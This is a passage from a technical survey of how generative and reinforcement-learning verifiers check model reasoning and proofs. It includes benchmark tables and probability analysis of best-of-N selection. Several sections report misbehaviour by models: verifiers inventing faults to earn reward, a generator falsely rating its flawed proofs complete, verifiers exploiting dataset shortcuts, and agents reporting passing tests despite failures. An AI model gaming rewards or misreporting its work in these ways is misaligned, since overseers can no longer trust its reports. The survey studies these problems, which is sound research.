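4. Sampling continued until 1,000 checks remained, split about evenly between right and wrong solutions.

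The 1,000 checks cover about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of the 712,000 in PRM800K. The filter also used the labels of solutions whose checks it discarded, so the total number of labels used is somewhat higher. Training the largest model took four and a half hours on a single GPU.

ThinkPRM needed so few labels because the model could already do most of the mathematical checking and mainly had to learn to do it reliably. Each training example contains about a thousand tokens of worked checking. A discriminative verifier learns from each label only whether a step is good or bad, so it needs many examples to infer why.

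Before training, the same models were unreliable when prompted to check solutions. Some tried to solve the problem instead, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. More than half of the smallest model's outputs contained no usable verdict. After training, the share of outputs without a usable verdict was between 1% and 3% for every model except QwQ.

The next table gives F1 scores on olympiad problems from ProcessBench. They measure the yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which is easier than finding the first wrong step, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores in the Qwen study. Random guessing scores 39.1.

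| Model | Prompted for a yes or no | Prompted to find the first wrong step as well | Trained as ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | not tested | 76.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | not tested | 73.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 77.7 | 87.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 65.4 | 73.1 |

With a better prompt, which also asks the judge to find the first wrong step, QwQ's gain from training falls from 22.5 points to 7.7. The smallest model's very large gain must come mostly from learning to finish its reasoning and give a verdict, since its prompted score was far below chance.

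Khalifa and colleagues also trained discriminative verifiers from the same base models on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat these verifiers by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. It also scored about 5 points higher when the 1.5-billion-parameter versions guided a search on MATH problems, and did as well or better when the larger versions chose among finished solutions.

ThinkPRM kept its lead in other fields, although both kinds of verifier had trained only on mathematics. It was 8 points ahead on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 points ahead on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These tests had only 86 questions and 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. The search on MATH was also small, with 100 problems. ThinkPRM led each time, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, and none of these tasks involved an agent.

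Khalifa and colleagues tested the filter separately by training one verifier on 65,000 checks that matched the human labels at every step, and another on 128,000 checks that only had to match on the final verdict. The verifier trained on the smaller, stricter dataset was clearly better. The looser filter is easier to apply because it needs no step labels, and *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses it to train generative outcome verifiers.

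Even the strict filter requires real checking only when a solution contains an error. If every step is right, a verifier can match all the labels by approving each step without examining it.

Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its performance on MATH but lowered its scores in other fields. A developer who wants one verifier for many kinds of task may therefore be better off with less training data.

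### More computation per verdict

A generative verifier can use more tokens on a hard case by writing several checks or one longer check. Khalifa and colleagues lengthened the checks by inserting phrases such as "Let me double check" when the model was about to stop. On 200 olympiad problems, ThinkPRM improved with longer checks, while the prompted judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Averaging several checks worked about as well as writing one longer check with the same total number of tokens. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few checks, and eight were hardly better than four.

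Averaging removes mistakes that differ from one check to the next, but not a bias that all the checks share. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FARE-20B, a trained verifier, on flawed and sound solutions to recent olympiad problems. Voting did not help FARE-20B find errors, because it was consistently too lenient. A single check found the first error in 28.5% of flawed solutions, and a vote among eight checks found it in 28.3%. Voting did help with sound solutions, raising the share accepted from 76.2% to 87.3%.

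Training still helped this newer model. FARE-20B had a combined F1 score of 41.5, compared with 31.4 for its untrained base model, gpt-oss-20B, when prompted at a low reasoning setting. But trained verifiers quickly become outdated. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that general models such as Qwen3, with prompting alone, already outperform the much larger step verifier that Qwen released in early 2025.

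### Readable errors and false objections

A written check shows a developer which line to look at, and a critic can pass it on to the generator. The score of 0.999 for the cable solution doesn't point to any line. But the verdict can be right even when the objection is wrong, as in some of GenRM's examples.

In one problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution correctly adds 4 + 2 + 1.5 to get 7.5 hours, then makes a mistake in the percentage. GenRM rejected the solution, but it also marked the correct addition as wrong because the minutes "should be converted to hours first", which the solution had already done.

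In another problem, John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago, so Jim was 4 then and is 24 now. The solution being checked uses 2x and x for their ages 20 years ago, but then subtracts 20 again and gets 44. GenRM marked the mistaken subtraction as correct and only the last line as wrong. It correctly judged the final answer to be wrong, but a generator that followed its critique would fix the wrong line.

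Once ThinkPRM has marked one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too. In a long agent run, one false objection could therefore lead to many. Its scores are also a poor measure of confidence. They cluster near 0 and 1 because the probability of "yes" after a finished argument is rarely in between.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

Judges that choose the better of two answers often give reasons that human experts would not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. They classed the critique as flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of a trained 7-billion-parameter judge's. A critique can differ from the annotators' and still be sound, so the true rates may be lower.

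*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models reached the same verdict for different reasons. The task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that experts preferred. The experts' reasons included that the losing advertisements exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which only claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters. The best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons, and training a judge on verdicts alone lowered the share it gave.

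Knowing that a model's reasons differ from a human's does not reveal how the model reached its verdict. Zhou and colleagues studied this by changing the internal state of verifiers while the verifiers were checking solutions. The verifiers write one paragraph for each step of a solution and separate the paragraphs with blank lines. At the blank line before each new paragraph, the verifier's internal state already leans towards accepting or rejecting the step it is about to check.

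To test whether this leaning matters, Zhou and colleagues averaged the states that came before correct rejections and subtracted the average of those that came before mistaken approvals. They then added the difference to the state at every blank line. With this change, Qwen3-8B approved up to a third fewer flawed solutions. A similar change in the lenient direction reduced false rejections by up to 56.5%.

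The written checks changed as well. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The original verifier repeated the line and accepted it. The verifier altered to be stricter did the calculation, got x + 59 and rejected the step. So the verdict does not come from the written check alone, because something earlier shifts both in the same direction. But the check may still contribute to the verdict, since the altered verifier did a calculation that the original had skipped.

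Two other papers propose ways to test written reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changes a cue that carries no evidence while keeping the texts that a judge compares the same. If the ranking or the explanation then changes, something other than the texts has influenced it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) distinguishes between a rationale that lets the right verdict be decoded from the model's internal states and one that actually influences the verdict. It also describes a mask that stops the model from bypassing the rationale when it gives its verdict.

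Better training data might help too. *Judging the Justification* (2026) samples several judgments that reach the same correct verdict, rates how well each one supports that verdict, and trains the judge to prefer the better argument. A filter that checks only the verdict would treat all these judgments as equal.

### When a direct verdict is enough

A verifier trained without reasoning can end up stating a verdict with little or no checking. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one small model to solve problems and verify solutions at the same time. With extended reasoning switched off, its checks shrank from over 500 tokens to statements such as "The answer is correct" within 100 training steps, and they were much less accurate.

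A verifier has less need to reason when it can compare the answer with a reference. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave judges an expert's reference answer to exam questions and asked only for a 0 or a 1. Two large models from different companies agreed almost perfectly. Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 of these verdicts from the larger open model, without any rationales. The agreement doesn't prove that the models were right, but judging an answer is plainly easier with a reference than without one.

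Agents often leave behind evidence that a verifier can check. A coding agent may report that all tests passed when its log shows two failures, and the verifier only has to compare the two. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, studied a 2-billion-parameter verifier that lists the unsupported passages in such reports. An empty list means the verifier found nothing wrong, so the verdict is known as soon as the list either closes empty or begins its first entry. On 2,015 reports, stopping at that point and supplying the fixed opening of the list in advance cut processing time from 446 seconds to 68. The F1 score was 83.43, compared with 83.41 for the full output.

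This verifier writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation could not have improved the verdict. The experiment does not show whether reasoning beforehand would have caught more errors. There was room for improvement, since the shortened version missed 226 of the 1,014 faulty reports and raised false alarms on 87 of the 1,001 sound ones. That version also does not indicate where the error is, which a developer or an agent would need to know to fix it.

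Better verdicts on a fixed test also do not guarantee a better training reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies in eight matched settings, using either judges that reason first or judges that answer directly. By the end of training, the policies' Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, had fallen from their peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 points with direct judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the larger drop.

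## Training a verifier by reinforcement learning

GenRM and ThinkPRM learn by imitating filtered written checks. This training does not test whether the verifier reaches the right verdict when it writes its own check.

Reinforcement learning rewards the verifier directly for correct verdicts, so nobody has to write or filter example checks. The verifier writes a check of a solution that already has a label, a program compares the verdict with the label, and training makes checks that reach correct verdicts more likely. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the label records whether the solution's answer matches a reference answer.

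The verifiers described below mostly use an algorithm called GRPO. As Yang and colleagues explain, GRPO does without the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. Instead, the verifier writes several checks of the same solution, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

advantage of a check = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the verifier writes four checks of a flawed solution. Three reject it and get a reward of 1, and one accepts it and gets 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct check has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes the tokens of the first three checks more likely and those of the fourth less likely. If all four reach the same verdict, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the verifier learns nothing from that solution.

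### Scoring proofs

Many mathematical proofs have no final answer that a program could check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it could not score 1.

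The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score. Its reward depends on how close that score is to the expert's:

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A second reward is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't, and the two are multiplied together.

This reward makes 0.5 a safe guess, because it always earns at least half the maximum reward. If a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1, then predicting 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5. So a single score can't be read as a probability of correctness, whereas it could be after training with cross-entropy. DeepSeekMath-V2 gets finer estimates by averaging many checks of the same proof.

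### Right scores with invented faults

Suppose a proof omits one case and the expert scores it 0.5. The verifier could give the same score after identifying the missing case or after wrongly claiming that a valid inequality is false. Either response earns the full reward, so the training does not discourage the verifier from inventing faults.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the stated faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these marks in the same way that the verifier had learned to score proofs. The verifier's reward then became a product:

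reward = format reward × score reward × quality of the analysis

Because the rewards are multiplied rather than added, an analysis with the right score but a quality of 0 now earns nothing. Shao and colleagues trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert marks so that one model could do both tasks.

The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the reward, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

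A separate team later tested the idea in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where experts marked the errors in proofs of university and doctoral exam problems. A general model then compared each verifier's analysis with the experts' notes, which is easier than judging the analysis without them. Even strong prompted judges often reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that held up against the notes.

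Kong and colleagues then trained a verifier from Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, adding one component at a time. The table shows results on 94 held-out proofs, scored only on the verdict. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
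| Intern-S2-Preview, prompted | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for the reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More hard proofs added to the training data | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired, sound proofs added as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject more flawed proofs, but the test had so few proofs that the difference is only a handful of cases. The balance of correct and flawed proofs in the training data mattered far more. Hard proofs are mostly wrong, so adding them made the verifier reject too readily. Kong and colleagues corrected this by also adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions.

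The trained verifier beat GPT-5.5 even with a single check, but it had an advantage because it had learned from about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs from the same benchmark.

Another way to prevent invented faults is to have the verifier report each fault in a form that a program can check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a verifier for images, replaces the written explanation with boxes drawn around the faulty regions.

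### Prover and verifier in a loop

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked this generator to write a proof and judge it in the same output, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis

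The generator gets a reward of 0 for output in the wrong format and 1 for a complete proof with an accurate self-analysis. If the proof has a fatal flaw, the reward is 0.24 when the generator explains the flaw properly and 0 when it claims that the proof is complete. If the proof has a small gap, the reward is 0.62 when the self-analysis describes the gap and at most 0.50 when the generator gives itself full marks. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it. The prompt also includes a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

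The verifier supplies both the proof score and the standard for the self-score, so the generator is rewarded for matching the verifier's judgments even when they are wrong. This makes reward hacking possible.

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. Expert labels become slow and expensive at this point. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

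1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these meta-checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the meta-checks, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

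The procedure assumes that repeated checks catch faults that a single check misses, and that confirming a stated fault is easier than finding one. If each check has a 20% chance of catching a fault, at least one of eight independent checks will catch it 83% of the time. But the checks come from the same model and may all miss the same kinds of fault. When every check misses a fault, the label is 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of fault.

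This procedure replaced human labelling completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but do not give the rate of agreement.

### The search and its results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the same model to generate and verify proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof for each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

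Passing 64 checks is good evidence against a flaw that the verifier has some chance of detecting. A flaw that each check catches 5% of the time would survive 64 independent checks only about 4% of the time, but one that each check catches 1% of the time would survive more than half the time.

Mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search and accepted full solutions to 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 4 of the 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120; the top human score was 90. Across the three competitions, the model fully solved 20 of 24 problems, and each of those solutions had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the generator usually identified real faults in its own proof.

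DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half and was competitive with it on the advanced half. DeepThink had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

Two other experiments are much weaker evidence because the verifier itself graded them. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category of a set of 91 in-house problems, as judged by a majority of eight checks. But only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy this kind of verifier. In the second experiment, the verifier gave higher scores to proofs after repeated self-revision, and to the proofs that the generator rated best. Those scores show that the generator and the verifier agree, but not that the proofs are correct.

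The expert grades show that the whole system works, but not how much the trained verifier contributed compared with the strong generator and the enormous amount of computing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that Huang and Yang also reached gold-medal level in 2025 by running a loop of checking and revision on publicly available models, with no special training. It also lists systems that have since gone further, such as Aletheia, which works on research-level mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the search method to a compact 30-billion-parameter model.

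### Rewards that need cheaper labels

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to score both proofs and analyses. Other teams have trained verifiers with labels that are easier to get.

DeepSeek had already trained DeepSeek-GRM, a judge for general questions, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. For each question, the judge writes its own principles, criticises each response, and scores it from 1 to 10. Its reward is +1 if the response marked best in the dataset gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The labels are ordinary preference data without reasons.

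Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on critiques that had led to the right choice. When the model could not find the right choice, they put the answer in the prompt, but some of the resulting critiques used shortcuts instead of properly comparing the responses. Reinforcement learning, which needs no such hints, raised the average over four benchmarks slightly, from 68.8 after fine-tuning to 69.9. Reinforcement learning alone, without the filtered critiques, reached 68.7, about the same as fine-tuning alone.

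Combining 32 critiques per question raised the score to 71.0, just below the 71.3 of GPT-4o, a 2024 model prompted to act as a judge. The score reached 72.8 when a second model selected which half of the critiques to count. This model predicts whether a critique ranks the responses correctly. Unlike DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier, it is not trained on labels for whether the critique's stated reasons are true.

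In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gain for judging single steps in mathematics. They divided each solution into steps with one purpose each, and ran 16 continuations from every step to estimate the chance of success. In one version, a step is labelled good if the chance of success after it, divided by the chance before it, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that lowers the chance from 60% to 30% is labelled bad, although it would be good under Math-Shepherd's hard label. The verifier reasons about one step at a time and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label.

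The next table separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of written reasoning. It gives average F1 scores for finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, with this kind of step label.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, score only | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Imitation of filtered written checks | 23.1 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
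| Reinforcement learning, reasoning first | 36.2 | 60.5 |

A verifier trained by imitation did no better than a supervised one that writes nothing, and its training loss soon stopped falling. Imitation worked well for ThinkPRM, but ThinkPRM started from models that already reasoned at length, and it had human step labels to filter the checks. In the smaller StepWiser model, almost all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The larger model gained about as much from reasoning before the verdict as it did from reinforcement learning.

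Xiong and colleagues had to fix two problems in training. The larger model soon gave the same verdict in all four checks of a step, so GRPO had nothing to compare and the model stopped improving after about 200 updates. They changed the limits on each update to keep the verdicts more varied. They also had to use equal numbers of good and bad steps. With 56.5% good steps instead of 50%, the larger model judged steps good too often, and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

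Labelling the steps took about 14 days on eight GPUs. StepWiser's best single-check score was 61.9, well below the 73.5 that Qwen's supervised 7-billion-parameter verifier scored on the same benchmark. That verifier started from a model specialised in mathematics and learned from labels that a much larger judge had filtered. Better labels and a better starting model can therefore matter more than the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

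*RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier in turn, with one verifier update for every three generator updates. The verifier judges every step and then the whole solution, but apart from a format bonus, its reward depends only on the final verdict. Training therefore needs no step labels, only the known answers to the problems.

At first the generator got most problems wrong, so the verifier could earn high rewards by always answering "incorrect", and it soon did. Weighting each example in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in its class fixed this. With 16 right solutions and 64 wrong ones, each right solution counts twice as much as each wrong one.

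RL Tango's verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a prompted model of the same size. Larger prompted models scored higher, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 49.3 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 52.7. The comparison with StepWiser suggests that step labels help, though the two verifiers also differ in training data and in how they present the steps.

Training the generator and verifier together mattered in a small experiment on joining the last letters of words. When the verifier stayed fixed, its inaccurate step verdicts made the generator perform worse than training on final answers alone.

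These methods all reward the verdict or the stated reasons. Training can also reward a critic when its feedback improves the agent's next attempt.

### Strictness or understanding

Reinforcement learning can make a verifier stricter without making it better at mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts, rewarding it for agreeing with the verdict. On 204 proofs from recent competitions, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 54.0%. But with a stricter prompt, the untrained model reached 57.6% and had a slightly higher F1 score than the trained model.

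They then tested the verifier on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions had the right answer. Among the solutions that the verifier accepted, the share with the right answer rose from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. It accepted 17.2% of the solutions with the right answer, down from 67.4%. Some of those solutions may have deserved rejection for poor reasoning, but Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier had mostly learned to object to missing justifications and to set a better threshold, rather than to check the mathematics.

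A verifier can also score well by exploiting shortcuts in the data. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule judged 65% of the test proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more correct proofs than others, often separate sections with hyphens. A reward based only on the verdict would reinforce this rule as readily as real checking.

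### Rejecting a proof for one fault

DeepSeekMath-V2's search accepts a proof only if every check passes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. A pessimistic verifier checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check reports a fault. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling, by contrast, counts a fault only after other checks confirm it.

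Suppose each check has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw. If a proof is rejected when any check flags it, eight independent checks would reject the flawed proof 94% of the time, while a majority vote among them would reject it only about 6% of the time. However, the any-flag rule also rejects more sound proofs as checks are added. If each check wrongly flags a sound proof 2% of the time, eight checks would reject it 15% of the time, and 64 checks would reject it 73% of the time.

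Huang and colleagues made the checks more efficient by examining the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, and stopping at the first fault. With GPT-5-mini and at most seven checks per proof, this raised the rejection rate for flawed olympiad proofs from about 66% to 82%, but it also raised false rejections from 8% to 15%.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5's rejections that had been counted as false and found that nine identified critical errors the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors, and two were nonsense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Objections from a weak verifier therefore need a second check, but those from a strong one often do not.

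Pessimistic checking also helped Gemini 3 Pro solve problems, with no extra training. When the model revised its proofs after such checks, its score on the 2025 IMO rose from 13 to 22 out of 42 points, but it used almost eight times as many tokens. Repeating the full check 12 times used even more tokens and gave a score of 17. These results come from single runs on six problems, and the score on one problem fell.

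An agent that works on open problems shows another way this rule can fail. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) required all three prompted models to approve each proof. In 10 of 12 cases, one of the models returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system recorded as a rejection, so even a correct proof could not have passed. Nothing in the output revealed the problem.

Dropping the extra judges would also have been risky. In three cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved a claimed solution to the open problem, but GPT-5.4 rejected it. Xu and colleagues recommend recording failed checks separately from rejections and alerting the operator when a check fails.

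## Theory: what an imperfect verifier can add

Elementary probability shows how much a verifier's false acceptances and false rejections each matter.

Take a system that draws attempts one at a time and submits the first one the verifier accepts. Its accuracy on a task depends on three numbers: the generator's success rate p, the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate, TPR), and the false positive rate, FPR. An attempt is right and passes with probability p × TPR. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The share of passing attempts that are right is therefore

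accuracy = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, and let p be the fraction of attempts that are correct. If p is 0.3, the accuracy among accepted attempts is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If p is 0.05, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or about 19%. The verifier almost quadruples the success rate on the harder task, but about four out of five accepted attempts are still wrong.

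When the verifier accepts an attempt, the odds that the attempt is right are multiplied by TPR / FPR, which is 4.5 here. Raising the probability from 5% to 90% would take a factor of 171. With TPR still at 0.9, the verifier could accept only about one in 190 wrong attempts.

### Why more attempts don't raise the ceiling

After a rejection, the next attempt has the same chance of being right and the same chance of being wrongly accepted, so extra attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes. At p = 0.3, the system submits a correct answer 27% of the time with one attempt, 43% with up to two and 61% with up to five. More attempts can never raise this above 66%, because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. A false rejection only uses up one attempt.

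*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) looked for this ceiling in short programming tasks. The verifier was the original set of unit tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and much larger test suites determined which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on their age. It also doesn't require weaker models' mistakes to be harder to detect, because a lower p is enough to reduce the share of passing programs that are correct.

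The formula applies to one task at a time. If half the tasks have p = 0.55 and half have p = 0.05, applying the formula to the average p of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 66%, but the actual accuracy is 52%. Differences in difficulty also make late acceptances less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. An acceptance is then right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second, and 42% on the third, because most tasks that reach the later attempts are hard.

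If a wrong submission does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt is not worth making, even if computing is free. In the HumanEval experiments, when a wrong submission was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both TPR and FPR. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. The area under this curve is the AUC.

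Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that p and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy on a given task, both for submitting the first accepted attempt and for best-of-N. For best-of-N, the formula is

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and T(F) is the TPR at a false positive rate of F. The term after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong attempt scores highest. Any of the N attempts could score highest, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of all wrong attempts would score higher than a given wrong attempt, each other attempt scores lower than it with probability ψ(F). The given attempt scores highest only if all N − 1 others score lower. The integral averages over the possible values of F.

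With two attempts, the formula reduces to a gain of p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1) over a single attempt, so AUC is all that matters. As N grows, the winner comes from higher and higher scores, and the result depends only on the very start of the curve:

limit = s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

Here s is the slope of the curve at the origin, the ratio of TPR to FPR among the very highest scores. This is the acceptance formula with s in place of TPR / FPR. The limit is 100% only if some correct attempts score higher than every wrong one.

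The next table works this out for three invented verifiers that only accept or reject. Best-of-N picks at random among the accepted attempts, or among all attempts if the verifier rejects every one. The generator's success rate is 30%, and each verifier has an AUC of 0.85.

| Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 45% | 59% | 59% |
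| 90% | 20% | 45% | 65% | 66% |
| 72% | 2% | 45% | 84% | 94% |

When there are many attempts to choose from, the best verifier is the one that rejects more than a quarter of the correct ones. This can't be inferred from the best-of-2 results. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N results at small N are compatible with almost any result at large N. In their experiments on school mathematics, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, both prompted as judges, chose equally well among a few answers, but the larger model chose better when there were more.

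They also show that submitting the first accepted attempt is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, as long as the ROC curve never bends upwards. The middle verifier in the table reaches 66% this way with an average of 2.4 attempts, slightly better than best-of-8.

A verifier with a good ROC curve is little use if the generator almost never produces a correct answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore analyses the curve together with the generator's coverage of correct answers.

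### When checking is easier than solving

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the name generation-verification gap to the improvement that a verifier produces by filtering or reweighting a generator's answers:

gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering

For the verifier in the first example, the gap is 36 points at p = 0.3 and 14 points at p = 0.05. A relative version divides the gain on each task by the largest possible gain, 1 − p, which gives 51% and 15%.

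People usually expect a gap because checking is easier than solving. Solving a large sudoku can require a very long search with any known method, while checking a completed grid takes one pass. But a model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has little basis for judging a proposed answer. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point on trivia for Qwen2 models of every size, including the largest, which answered 41% of the questions correctly.

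On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 9% to 26% by filtering its own answers, but the models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. A simple check doesn't help a model that cannot carry it out reliably. These were base models from 2024, so the sizes at which the gap appeared are out of date.

Agent tasks often contain both easy and hard checks. Running the user's example shows at once whether the SymPy patch stops the crash. It is much harder to establish that the patch doesn't break any other expression, since a single failure would disprove this and tests can't cover every expression.

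Song and colleagues found that the gap also grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose remaining errors were harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier whose false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generator improved. If TPR stayed at 0.9, accuracy among accepted answers would rise from 30% to 55% at the first rate, but only from 60% to 62% at the second.

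### Shared blind spots

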